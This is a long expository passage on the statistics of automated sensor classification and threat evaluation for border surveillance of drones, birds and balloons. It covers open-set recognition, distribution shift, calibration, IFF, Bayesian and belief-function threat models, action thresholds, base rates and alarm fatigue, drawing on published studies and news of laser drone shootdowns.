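The object is most likely a balloon. If the designers left "balloon" off the class list, the same evidence makes "drone" the most likely label, at 56%. Neither sensor has failed. The software divides the probability among the classes it has, and the missing wingbeat fits a drone better than a bird.

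The radar and camera likelihoods are the same for balloons and drones, so these two measurements cannot distinguish them. The five-to-one ratio in favour of the balloon comes entirely from the prior. If the two priors were swapped, the result would be 74% drone. A unit that copies its priors from another sector, or from a season with different winds, could therefore mislabel an object even with accurate sensors.

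A measurement that differs between balloons and drones would largely settle the question. Suppose the radar now observes the object for half a second, and that it detects rotor micro-Doppler from 90% of drones but falsely reports it for 2% of birds and balloons. If the radar detects rotors, the probability of a drone rises from 15% to 89%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to about 2%.

As with fused positions, the calculation is valid only if the sensors err independently, here within each class. If the radar likelihoods also rest on the absence of wingbeats, a gliding bird causes both sensors to err, and the calculation counts the same evidence twice. Using the radar alone gives very different probabilities of 54% for a bird, 38% for a balloon and 8% for a drone.

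Some real classifiers have no class for objects they are likely to meet. Tong and colleagues describe balloons and kites as easy to confuse with drones, but their data contain only drones and birds, so their classifier would have to call a balloon one or the other. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) reports a similar problem with a camera system that protects birds of prey from wind turbines. Its classifier mistook 1.1% of other objects for birds and missed 0.7% of birds, and it mistook significantly more objects for birds when the team included images of paragliders from a nearby airfield. For a border unit, the serious mistake is taking a balloon for a drone, and press reports describe a balloon shot down near El Paso.

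### Recognising that an object is unfamiliar

Adding a "balloon" class solves the problem for balloons, but no list of classes can cover everything that flies. Open-set recognition tries to build classifiers that label an object "unknown" when it fits none of the classes they were trained on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, contrasts this with the traditional approach, in which the system must assign every object to one of those classes.

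The simplest method rejects any object whose top score is below a limit, such as 60%. This catches some strange objects, but softmax can give a high score to something unlike any training example. A second method uses the summary numbers inside the network (the 512 in ResNet18) to measure how far the object is from the training examples. Both methods need a limit, and a stricter limit also rejects more ordinary birds and drones.

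Kulhandjian and Aslanyan tested the second method on simulated radar signals. They trained a network on two multi-rotor drones, a fixed-wing drone and a bird, then tested it with a racing drone and a six-rotor drone added that were not in the training data. With their preferred training method, the network labelled 91.1% of familiar objects correctly. Its AUROC for flagging the new drones was 0.557. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. In a related test with only the racing drone held out, the AUROC was 0.245, which means the system usually rated the new drone as less strange than the familiar objects.

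The network did separate the two new drones from each other in its summary numbers. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan regard this as the more important result because it could help analysts sort new models without retraining. But an operator benefits only if the system first notices that the object is new, and here it hardly did. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* proposes a longer process, in which the software rejects unfamiliar radio signals, groups them into new types and then retrains on them. The retraining helps the software identify later drones of the same type, but it happens after the first has passed.

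### Accuracy on familiar data

Tong and colleagues tested a classifier on tracks from a Chinese military counter-drone radar, which can detect an object with a cross-section of 0.01 square metres at 2 km or more. They had 9,949 tracks of birds and of commercial drones flown for the study, and used a camera to check which each object was. For each track, the classifier received the first five radar detections, with 15 measurements such as height, speed and change of direction. It correctly identified 80% of the drones in the test set and misclassified 3.15% of the birds as drones.

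The published rates are consistent with a test set of 40 drones and 571 birds. On those numbers, the classifier found 32 drones, missed eight and labelled 18 birds as drones. Of its 50 drone labels, 64% were right. This share, called the positive predictive value, would be lower where drones are rarer. With only 40 drones in the test, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%. A plain transformer given the same measurements found 29 drones (72.5%), only three fewer than the new design.

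The radar takes two seconds per scan, so a label based on five detections takes about ten seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres in that time. Waiting for ten detections raised the share of drones found to 84% but doubled the delay. With fifteen, the share fell to 77%, which Tong and colleagues attribute partly to having fewer tracks long enough to use. The authority supervising the project chose the test tracks in advance, so the team could not pick easy ones, but Tong and colleagues do not say whether those tracks came from a different site or season.

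Karahan and Şanlıöz show that a classifier's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how the test data are chosen. They examined a public archive of 4,849 spectrograms from a 10 GHz radar, in six classes: three kinds of rotor, a quadcopter, a "bionic bird", and a bird and a rotor together. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each class) was 97.7% when they drew the test images at random. It fell to 88.6% when they trained mostly on images early in the archive's numbering and tested on later ones.

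The likely reason is that neighbouring images in the archive resemble each other. In a random draw, most test images have a near neighbour in the training set, so the network does well by recognising images much like those it was trained on. Karahan and Şanlıöz confirmed the resemblance in all six classes but could not explain it, because the archive does not record the session, distance or angle of each image. They caution that the 88.6% does not measure performance at a new site either, and that results for the "bionic bird" may not apply to natural birds.

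### Accuracy when conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can come from a new place, camera, season or model of drone. Even a trivial change can reduce accuracy. Karahan and Şanlıöz trained a network on spectrograms in the archive's usual colours, then tested it on the same spectrograms in other colours. Accuracy fell to 59.6% when they swapped red and blue, 40.0% with another palette and 36.6% in greyscale. The echoes had not changed, so the network had learned to rely on the colours as well as the physical features of the echoes.

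Distance had a similar effect in *YOLOatr*, where Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on US Army thermal videos of vehicles in a desert by day and night. The four vehicles were a T-72 tank, another armoured vehicle, a pickup and an SUV, filmed from 1 to 2.5 km away. On other images from those distances, the detector scored 99.6% mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding and correctly labelling objects and penalises false detections. At 3 km it scored 37.7%.

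The first of those scores overstates the detector's accuracy. The Army database has one video per vehicle for each distance and time of day, so the test frames came from the same one-minute videos as the training frames. The second score comes from changing the distance by only 500 m, with the same vehicles, desert and type of camera. At 3 km the detector still scored 62% on the tank but only 16% on the pickup, which is far more common than a tank on most borders. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank's size and stronger heat signature helped.

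*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, describes a broader test, with new sites as well as new cameras. The researchers trained detectors on three public collections of thermal images and tested them on each other's images. A detector trained on harbour images from one collection missed 76% of the drones in the same collection's images of a university campus. One trained on CST, the largest and most varied collection, missed 64% of the drones in those campus images. It missed 99.9% of those in a third collection, which uses artificial colours and was filmed from the air.

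Even on test images from its own collection, the CST detector missed 54% of drones, although only 3% of its detections were false. A smaller version missed 42%, the lowest rate among the seven detectors that Lenhard and colleagues compared, but 37% of its detections were false. The larger detector's miss rate varied with the scene, from 12% over water to 22% against the sky and 68% in urban areas. It missed 65% of drones that were close in temperature to their background and 38% of the others.

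These are rates per image. A drone that crosses the view for ten seconds appears in hundreds of images, so a detector can miss half of them and still find the drone. But misses are more common against cluttered backgrounds, and a drone that stays in front of trees or buildings may go undetected for its whole flight. The camera can also cause a run of misses. In one sequence, an abrupt change in contrast, apparently from the camera's automatic adjustment, made the detector lose a drone that was still visible.

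*Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of counter-drone sensing, lists one detector's average precision as 97%, 68% and 50% on three sets of drone images. A single published accuracy figure is therefore little help in predicting how well a detector will work at a particular border. The table shows what the main tests covered.

| Study | Data and classes | Distance | Result | New site or weather in the test? |
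|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 9,949 radar tracks; drone or bird | Radar reach of at least 2 km | 80% of drones found; 3% of birds called drones | Not stated |
| Karahan and Şanlıöz | 4,849 radar spectrograms; six rotor and bird classes | Not recorded | 98% with random test images; 89% with late images | No |
| Safdar and colleagues | Thermal video; four vehicles | Trained at 1–2.5 km | 99.6% at those distances; 37.7% at 3 km | New distance only |
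| Lenhard and colleagues | Three thermal collections; drones | Up to 200 m in one collection | 46% of drones found within CST; 24% at a new site | Yes, new sites and cameras |

Varied training data help more than a better network. Lenhard and colleagues' detection scores on CST ranged from 0.13 to 0.75 depending on the training collection, but only from 0.65 to 0.76 depending on the network. A network trained on varied data can still fail in conditions missing from that data. When Karahan and Şanlıöz trained a network on four colour schemes, its worst result on those four averaged 89.9%, but it recognised fewer than 1% of the quadcopters in a fifth scheme kept out of training. A border force can train a network for rain, snow and fog if it has recordings of them, but it should still expect failures in conditions it did not think to record.

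An opponent can deliberately create a shift. A decoy imitates some of the cues a classifier relies on, and concealment removes them. Safdar and colleagues cite deliberate concealment as one reason military recognition is harder than civilian recognition, but their data come from vehicles driving in circles in a desert. Deceiving several sensors that measure different properties is generally harder than deceiving one, provided the software compares their results and reports any conflict.

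### Whether a score of 70% means 70%

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of the objects it labels "drone" with a score of 70%, about 70% should be drones. If only half of them are, the gap is 20 percentage points. Engineers usually sort predictions into bands of similar confidence, measure the gap in each band and take the weighted average, which they call the expected calibration error.

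Accuracy and calibration are separate properties. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is well calibrated overall, but its scores don't help the operator tell doubtful cases from clear ones. One that is right 95% of the time could still mislead the operator by reporting 99% confidence in the cases it gets wrong.

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number, T, before the softmax step. With T = 2, the goose's scores change from 70% drone, 25% bird and 5% balloon to 54%, 32% and 14%. The order stays the same, so the label does too. Engineers choose T using labelled examples kept out of training.

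That choice carries over only to similar data. When Karahan and Şanlıöz fitted T on images in four colour schemes, the average gap fell from 5.8 to 5.0 points for the network trained on all four but rose from 7.1 to 7.9 for the network trained on one. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research in which calibration worsened under distribution shift even where accuracy partly held up. In fog, or with a new type of drone, an operator may therefore see the usual high confidence scores on classifications that are wrong more often.

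*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that calibration was much more stable in current image classifiers than in older ones when the images differed from the training data. The tests used ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to small networks that process radar or thermal images.

Calibration also depends on how common each class is. If one object in fifteen is a drone in the test set but one in a thousand at the border, the same scores will greatly overstate the chance of a drone unless engineers correct them for the difference. Adjusting T also cannot give any probability to a class that is missing from the list.

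### IFF and the meaning of silence

A classifier's label does not show who an object belongs to, so for aircraft the system also uses an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. An interrogator, often mounted with the radar, transmits the query on 1,030 MHz, and a transponder on the aircraft replies on 1,090 MHz. The system uses the reply's direction and timing to match it to a track.

How strongly a transponder's reply identifies an aircraft depends on the mode. In the basic civil mode, the aircraft sends a four-digit code assigned by air traffic control. The 4,096 possible codes are not secret, so any aircraft with a transponder can send any of them. Military modes encrypt the exchange, and only a transponder loaded with the current key can reply correctly, so a valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. It can still mislead if an enemy has captured a working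 transponder, or if two aircraft fly close together and the software attaches the reply to the wrong track.

A missing reply is much weaker evidence, because a friendly aircraft can fail to answer for many reasons. Its transponder may be broken or switched off to avoid giving away its position, the crew may have loaded yesterday's key, or a hill may block the signal. Civil aircraft have no military key. IFF can therefore confirm that some aircraft are friendly, but it cannot confirm that an aircraft is hostile.

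Suppose 1,000 aircraft fly near a border in wartime, of which 500 are friendly, 450 neutral and 50 hostile. If 95% of the friendly aircraft and none of the others send the interrogator a valid encrypted reply, 475 aircraft reply and 525 do not. Those 525 comprise 25 friendly, 450 neutral and 50 hostile aircraft. An aircraft that does not reply therefore has only a 9.5% probability of being hostile, compared with 5% for all the aircraft.

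The lack of a transponder signal is even less informative for small objects such as the goose by the river. Many small military drones, including friendly ones, carry no transponder. The United States and the European Union require many civilian drones to broadcast an identity by radio, but the broadcast is unencrypted and a smuggler can disable it. A unit that flies its own drones has to supply their routes or live positions to the surveillance system, which can then mark the matching tracks as friendly.

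The same applies to people on foot. If a patrol reports its position, the software can label its tracks, but a farmer, an asylum seeker and an enemy scout all remain "person, unknown". None of these measurements shows what an unknown person intends.

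## Deciding whether the object is a threat

In late February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. Members of Congress then revealed that it belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, the agency the military was there to support. The agency had not told the Pentagon its drone would be in the area, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. The government called the drone "seemingly threatening" in a joint statement quoted in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026). The only reason it gave was that the drone was in military airspace.

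The object really was a drone, so even a perfect classifier would not have prevented the mistake. A smuggler, a hobbyist or a border guard could fly the same model on the same path, with identical echo, heat and speed. Officials counted more than 27,000 drones within about 500 m of the US southern border in the second half of 2024, according to Military Times' *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (2026). The United States has more than 1.7 million registered drones, so detecting one near the border gives little indication of who is flying it or why.

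*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), a report for the Australian defence department, divides threat into capability, intent and proximity. Capability is the ability to do damage, and software can estimate much of it from the object's type. Intent is the wish to do damage. Hammond calls intent "largely subjective" because officers infer it from behaviour, location and the political situation.

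Proximity is calculated from an object's position, speed and heading, so the result is the same whether a drone carries a bomb or cigarettes. Suppose a drone is flying due east at 20 metres a second, and a depot lies 6,000 m east and 400 m north of it. If the drone holds its course, it will reach its closest point to the depot in 300 seconds and miss it by 400 m. If it turns towards the depot at that point, it will need another 20 seconds to get there, so the warning time is 320 seconds.

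### The cues that air-defence officers use

In the late 1980s, the crew of USS Vincennes mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat, and the crew of USS Stark failed to recognise a real threat. The US Navy then funded research on how its officers judge aircraft. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises a series of these studies, whose participants averaged three and a half years of air-defence experience at sea.

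The officers drew on 18 cues but typically used only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The six that mattered most, in order, were:

- the country the aircraft probably came from
- its IFF reply
- intelligence reports
- altitude
- distance from a commercial air route
- radar emissions, which can reveal the type of aircraft

Course, speed, range, recent manoeuvres and visible weapons were among the other twelve. Crews often radio a warning, but the list does not include the response to it. Hammond does count responses to interrogation as evidence of intent. However, a pilot who ignores a warning may be attacking, trying to provoke the crew or listening on another frequency, and a small drone has nobody on board to hear it.

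The officers first assumed a type of aircraft, such as an airliner, rather than simply adding up the cues. Each type came with a starting threat rating and a range of expected values for each cue. Data outside the expected range raised the rating by an amount that depended on the cue. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a speed of 250 knots near a coast added 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots added 1.8. One surprising value in a top-six cue was often enough to change the rating, regardless of the other cues.

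Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that officers dropped their first assumption when the data conflicted with it. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, officers explained the conflict away or guessed at an intention that would fit. The first assumption is therefore very important, and a software label could well supply it, although the studies did not examine how officers formed theirs.

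Several of the leading cues are weak at a land border. A small drone has no IFF transponder, follows no air route and carries no radar. Its origin is little help, because farmers and smugglers across the border come from the same country. That leaves the officer with intelligence, altitude and movement, the cues on which a hobbyist's drone and a smuggler's drone are most likely to look alike.

### Fixed rules

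Many combat systems use if-then rules to turn cues, such as measurements and labels, into a threat level such as "high". A border unit might write a rule that marks a drone "high" if it has no registered flight and comes within 300 m of the depot. Anyone can read such a rule, check whether the software applied it correctly and change it.

But the rule doesn't account for measurement error. Suppose the drone is 305 m from the depot and the system's distance estimate has a standard deviation of 8.9 m, as in the earlier fusion example. The estimate will fall inside 300 m about 29% of the time, so the label can flicker between "high" and "low" while the drone hovers in one place. Rules also fail when an input is missing, for instance when the flight register is offline and the designers never decided what the system should do in that case.

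Fuzzy logic softens the boundaries between categories by letting a value belong partly to two of them, so that an altitude can be 0.3 "medium" and 0.7 "high". Van den Broek, van der Velde and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic threat evaluation for border security and surveillance*, considered this approach for ALFA, an EU project to detect low-flying aircraft and drones near the Strait of Gibraltar. They rejected it because border experts would have had to set both the categories and the rules, which would have depended on each other.

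### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network replaces yes-or-no answers with probabilities. Its inputs are the probability of each condition and a table showing how the conditions affect one another. In Hammond's example, which uses invented figures, the target has a 90% chance of being capable of an attack. Its chance of hostile intent is 70% if it is capable and 20% if it is not. The network multiplies the probabilities in each row of the table and adds the results.

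| Capable? | Hostile intent? | Probability of this combination | Chance that it is a threat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.630 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.661 |

The output is a 66.1% probability of a threat. Real networks have more conditions and update the figures as evidence arrives, so they can handle imperfect observations. For this reason, Johansson and Falkman (2008) built one for air defence in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*.

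The estimate's main weakness is the figure for hostile intent. Lowering the probability that a capable target has hostile intent from 70% to 10% reduces the network's estimate from 66.1% to 17.5%. Neither intent figure comes from a sensor, so the decimal place in 66.1% makes the estimate look better founded than it is.

A single probability also does not show how much evidence is behind it. The network can give 50% because strong evidence points both ways or because there is no evidence at all. Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues argue in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment* that probabilities cannot always represent what a commander knows, and they use belief functions instead. A designer using a Bayesian network could partly address this problem by running it with several figures for intent and reporting the range, which here is 17.5% to 66.1%.

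### Belief functions

Dempster–Shafer theory, the mathematics of belief functions, lets an expert leave part of a judgement open. Suppose an officer is between 70% and 90% sure that an aircraft with an active fire-control radar will launch a weapon. The officer assigns 0.7 to "will launch", 0.1 to "will not" and the remaining 0.2 to "unknown".

ALFA uses this method to judge each flying object as suspect (S), non-suspect (N) or unknown (U). For each indicator, such as speed or distance from a restricted area, an expert drags points on a graph to show how suspicious each value is. An object over a restricted area gets a high S. One far away gets a high U rather than a high N, because staying away from one forbidden place is no proof of innocence. The software combines two indicators like this:

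- S = S₁S₂ + S₁U₂ + U₁S₂
- N = N₁N₂ + N₁U₂ + U₁N₂
- U = 1 − S − N

The last line is a variant called Yager's rule, which treats conflict between indicators as ignorance. With three or more indicators, the software combines S and N across all of them, carrying U₁U₂ forward as the unknown part at each step, and then calculates U.

A hypothetical drone is near a restricted area (S = 0.6, U = 0.4) and flying unusually low (S = 0.5, U = 0.5). Together, the two indicators give S = 0.8 and U = 0.2. Van den Broek and colleagues found it hard to think of indicators of innocence other than a registered flight, so they added a constant "normal" indicator to stop the system from treating every object as suspicious. The table shows how much the result depends on the normal indicator.

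| Weight of the "normal" indicator | Suspect | Non-suspect | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

The operator sees a bar whose colour runs from green to red with the balance of S and N, and whose filled width shows how certain the assessment is. In the first row the bar would be red and 62% full, and in the second yellow and 32% full. So in a sector where the unit expects normal traffic, two suspicious signs mostly make the assessment less certain. That seems reasonable, but it means whoever sets the "normal" weight largely decides how suspicious the drone looks.

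The experts set these weights by judgement because the project had little historical data. Like the sensor-fusion formulas, the weights double-count evidence that is not independent, for instance if smugglers' drones fly low mainly because the restricted area lies in a valley. The project addresses this by merging strongly correlated measurements into one indicator, which works only if someone notices the correlation.

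Belief functions have a well-known paradox. If one indicator assigns 0.99 to smuggling and 0.01 to innocence, and another assigns 0.99 to military action and 0.01 to innocence, the standard combination rule classifies the object as innocent. ALFA avoids this by using only two categories, suspect and non-suspect, so it cannot indicate whether a suspect drone is more likely to carry hashish or explosives.

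Van den Broek and colleagues demonstrated the system on six example situations. They say its operational benefit still has to be proven in practice.

### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection learns from past tracks what usually happens and flags departures from it, whereas the other three methods need someone to specify what a threat looks like. In a simple version, the software divides the map into squares and the day into hours, then counts the past tracks of each type in each combination. If 300 of 10,000 past tracks crossed a ford between 06:00 and 07:00 and 2 crossed it between 02:00 and 03:00, the shares are 3% and 0.02%. If the software flags shares below 0.05%, a person at the ford at 02:30 triggers an alert and one at 06:30 does not.

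The output measures how rare an event is, not how likely it is to be harmful. Most rare events are innocent, such as a vet driving to a sick cow at night. Suspects also behave normally, as van den Broek and colleagues note, so a system such as Elbit's Frontier could ignore a smuggler who keeps to the morning routine. Even a smuggler who crosses at half past two every night will eventually become part of the routine if the software keeps learning and nobody removes those tracks. A buyer should therefore ask who reviews what the software has learned.

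### The probability at which to act

Suppose the software can give an honest probability p that an object is a threat. Whether to respond still depends on the cost of each mistake. Acting against a harmless object has a cost C(false alarm), and failing to act against a real threat has a cost C(miss). If correct decisions cost nothing, the average cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm) and the average cost of doing nothing is p × C(miss). Acting is cheaper when p is above

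p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The costs in this table are illustrative, but the thresholds follow from them.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a patrol | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Jam the drone's radio link | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Shoot down a small drone over empty land | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Shoot when the object may be a crewed aircraft | 500 | 50 | 91% |

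A patrol that usually finds nothing can therefore be worth sending. The threshold rises if the response often fails. If patrols catch only half the smugglers they chase, each chase saves an average of 25 instead of 50, and the threshold becomes about 4%. The threshold also varies by location. If a miss causes a loss of 50 at a fuel depot but only 5 in an empty field, the patrol threshold is 2% at the depot and 17% in the field. C-UAS Hub's *Real-Time Threat Assessment with Imperfect Sensor Data* describes a policy that raises an alarm when the probability of attack passes a limit set for each location.

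The decision also depends on resources, since a unit with two patrols can respond to only two objects at once, even if nine are above 2%. In ALFA, the operator moves a threshold line according to how harmful the threat would be and what forces are available.

The formula works only if p is a probability. ALFA's suspicion and uncertainty values would first have to be converted into one, usually by dividing the unknown part equally among the possibilities, as Hammond does. In the example with a high "normal" weight, this turns 0.16 suspect and 0.68 unknown into a 50% probability of a suspect. Even a drone with no suspicious signs, at 0.3 non-suspect and 0.7 unknown, gets a probability of 35%, which is far above the patrol threshold, so the unit would send a patrol only because it lacked information. Keeping the two values separate avoids this, but then a person has to decide how much uncertainty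 justifies a response.

### One label for two decisions

The classifier scored the object by the river as 70% likely to be a drone. If one in ten drones on that course is a threat, and birds and balloons never are, the probability that the object is a threat is 7%. That is above the threshold for sending a patrol and well below the threshold for shooting, but the screen shows only a red symbol and "priority 1".

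Of 100 such objects, 7 would be threats and 93 would be harmless. Using the costs in the table, ignoring all of them would cost 350, sending a patrol to each would cost 93, and shooting at each would cost 4,650. Sending patrols would therefore be better than doing nothing, but shooting would be much worse.

No single threshold for the "threat" label suits both the patrol commander and an operator with a laser. If the software marks everything above 2% as a "threat", the operator may fire at objects that are almost certainly harmless. If it marks only objects above 50%, the commander won't be told about the object by the river. A screen could instead show the probability itself, or use separate labels such as "check" and "possible attack", each with its own threshold. Even then, a probability above the threshold would not make a shot lawful.

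There is also usually an option between firing and doing nothing, such as sending a patrol or checking a camera. If that can settle the question in time, waiting risks much less harm than missing a real threat, and the threshold for firing goes up. When a drone is two minutes from the depot, there may be no time to check, so waiting could do nearly as much harm as a miss.

The distinction now matters in practice on the Texas border. The military began using a laser against suspicious drones in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 August 2026 and had brought down 11 of them by 7 September, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. A system adequate for directing patrols would have to meet a much stricter standard to direct that weapon.

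### Labels for intent

A model needs correctly labeled past examples to learn to recognize threats. Researchers can confirm an object's type by flying a known drone or checking a camera, but they usually cannot confirm intent. A drone that turned back may have been scouting or lost, and once a laser has destroyed a drone, no one can observe where it was going. The Pentagon said that drug cartels had operated the first three drones the laser shot down in August, but CBS News' *U.S. military uses laser to shoot down 3 cartel drones* describes the link only as alleged. Labeling those flights "hostile" in a database would therefore record the military's belief.

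The easiest substitute for knowing what each object was is the decision an operator made at the time. Suppose a sector tracks 1,000 objects, of which 40 are smugglers. Operators send patrols to 60 objects and find 20 smugglers. The database then has 60 objects labelled as threats, 40 of them harmless, and 940 labelled as non-threats, 20 of them smugglers. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would score 100% when tested against them, but it would actually find half the smugglers, and a third of its alerts would be correct.

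Using only the patrols' findings as labels would remove the 40 harmless objects from the "threat" group, but the 20 smugglers whom nobody checked would still count as harmless. If the model then decides where patrols go, they will mostly find smugglers who resemble those already caught. The Army's forecasting model for the southern border has the same feedback loop.

The Navy research has a milder form of this weakness. Liebhaber and Feher compared a rule-based algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced officers and found a correlation of 0.71. The reported significance level suggests that the comparison covered only about ten tracks. More importantly, it measured the algorithm's agreement with officers rather than its accuracy. An algorithm could agree with them perfectly and repeat all their mistakes, including those caused by their reluctance to abandon a first assumption.

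When researchers stage drone flights, they know for certain which ones to label as threats. Bezema's (2022) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Identification using Radar*, used flying experiments as the basis for recognising drone threats from their past behaviour on radar. But a volunteer playing an attacker flies the way researchers expect attackers to fly, and real attackers may fly differently.

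Random checks are the most direct way to find out what operators and software have missed, because they cover objects that nobody suspects. They are also expensive, since checking 5% of the 940 unsuspected objects in the invented sector would take 47 extra patrols and find one smuggler on average. A border force would need many months of such checks to estimate its miss rate with any precision, and the accurate label for unchecked objects would still be "unknown".

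## Error rates when real threats are rare

Suppose the sensors in one border sector track 10,000 objects a day, of which 5 are threats. The software raises an alert on 95% of the threats (its detection rate) and on 2% of the harmless objects (its false alarm rate). The table shows an average day.

| | Threats | Harmless objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4.75 | 199.9 | 204.65 |
| No alert | 0.25 | 9,795.1 | 9,795.35 |
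| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

Of about 205 alerts, 4.75 are real, so the positive predictive value is 2.3%. The software also misses one threat every four days. Yet its accuracy, the share of all objects it classifies correctly, is 98%. Software that never raised an alert would score 99.95%, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a system's value at a border.

The general formula, with π for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, is

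positive predictive value = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Raising the detection rate, D, to 100% would increase the share of alerts that are real only from 2.3% to 2.4%. For half the alerts to be real, the software could produce no more than 4.75 false alarms a day among 9,995 harmless objects. Its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or 1/42 of its present level.

The next table keeps both rates the same and changes only the number of threats.

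| Threats among 10,000 objects | Alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 247 | 19% |
| 500 | 665 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 4,850 | 98% |

A maker that tests its software on equal numbers of threats and harmless objects can truthfully report that 98% of the alerts were correct. Tong and colleagues tested a radar classifier on tracks of which about one in fifteen was a drone, and 64% of its drone labels were correct. With the same error rates in this sector, about 1.3% of its alerts would be correct, assuming that all the threats are drones and everything else is a bird.

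Doctors often mistake a test's detection rate for the probability that a positive result is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast-cancer screening, where a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. Because about 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. A commander who hears "95% detection" could easily make the same mistake and assume that 95% of alerts are real threats.

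### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

The software gives each object a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) measures how well the software ranks threats above harmless objects.

The table shows four points on one such curve, calculated by assuming that the scores of threats and harmless objects follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the example's 95% and 2%.

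| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Alerts per day | Share that are real | Threats missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 1,004 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2% | 95% | 205 | 2.3% | 8 |
| 0.2% | 79% | 24 | 17% | 31 |
| 0.03% | 61% | 6 | 50% | 59 |

The AUROC is 0.996 in all four rows, close to a perfect 1. It covers false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but a border unit can only work with a very low rate. A buyer therefore needs the detection and false alarm rates at the threshold the unit will use. This information is often missing in other fields too. Courts use risk scores to decide whom to release before trial, and according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the main studies of these scores usually report the area under the curve but rarely the positive predictive value at the working threshold.

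A stricter threshold makes each alert more likely to be correct, but it also rejects more real threats along with harmless objects. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that flag people who match a set number of suspicious attributes. As that number rises, the positive predictive value approaches 100%, but the system flags almost nobody.

A second check can do better than a stricter threshold. Suppose a camera examines every object the radar flags, confirms 95% of the threats and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless objects. The unit then gets 8.5 alerts a day, of which 53% are real, and misses one threat every two days. But if the camera makes the same mistake as the radar on half of the harmless objects, 100 false alarms a day remain and only 4% of the alerts are real.

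### What many false alarms do to people

At 205 alerts a day, the sector gets one every seven minutes on average. If an operator takes five minutes to check each alert on camera, checking them all takes 17 hours a day. There are 42 false alarms for each real alert, and about one in five eight-hour shifts has only false alarms.

Alarm fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect, is the tendency to respond more slowly or less often after many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible. Most of the resulting alarms are false, so operators lose trust in the system and may react late to a real one. Their response is partly reasonable, since an operator who ignored every alert in the example would be right about 98%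 of them.

Experiments disagree on how much false alarms weaken people's responses to later warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching. Drivers whose first two warnings were true moved over faster at the third than drivers who had received false alarms, but those who had received two false alarms did no worse than those who had received one.

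In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored the warnings whether or not the system was reliable. It cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates, and another in which false alarms helped because drivers who had stopped relying on the system noticed hazards it missed. A few warnings during a drive are also a poor model of 68 alerts in a shift. Some loss of attention at a border post is very likely, but these results cannot predict how much.

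### What rare threats do to people

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if no machine is involved, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that trained observers miss rare targets too.

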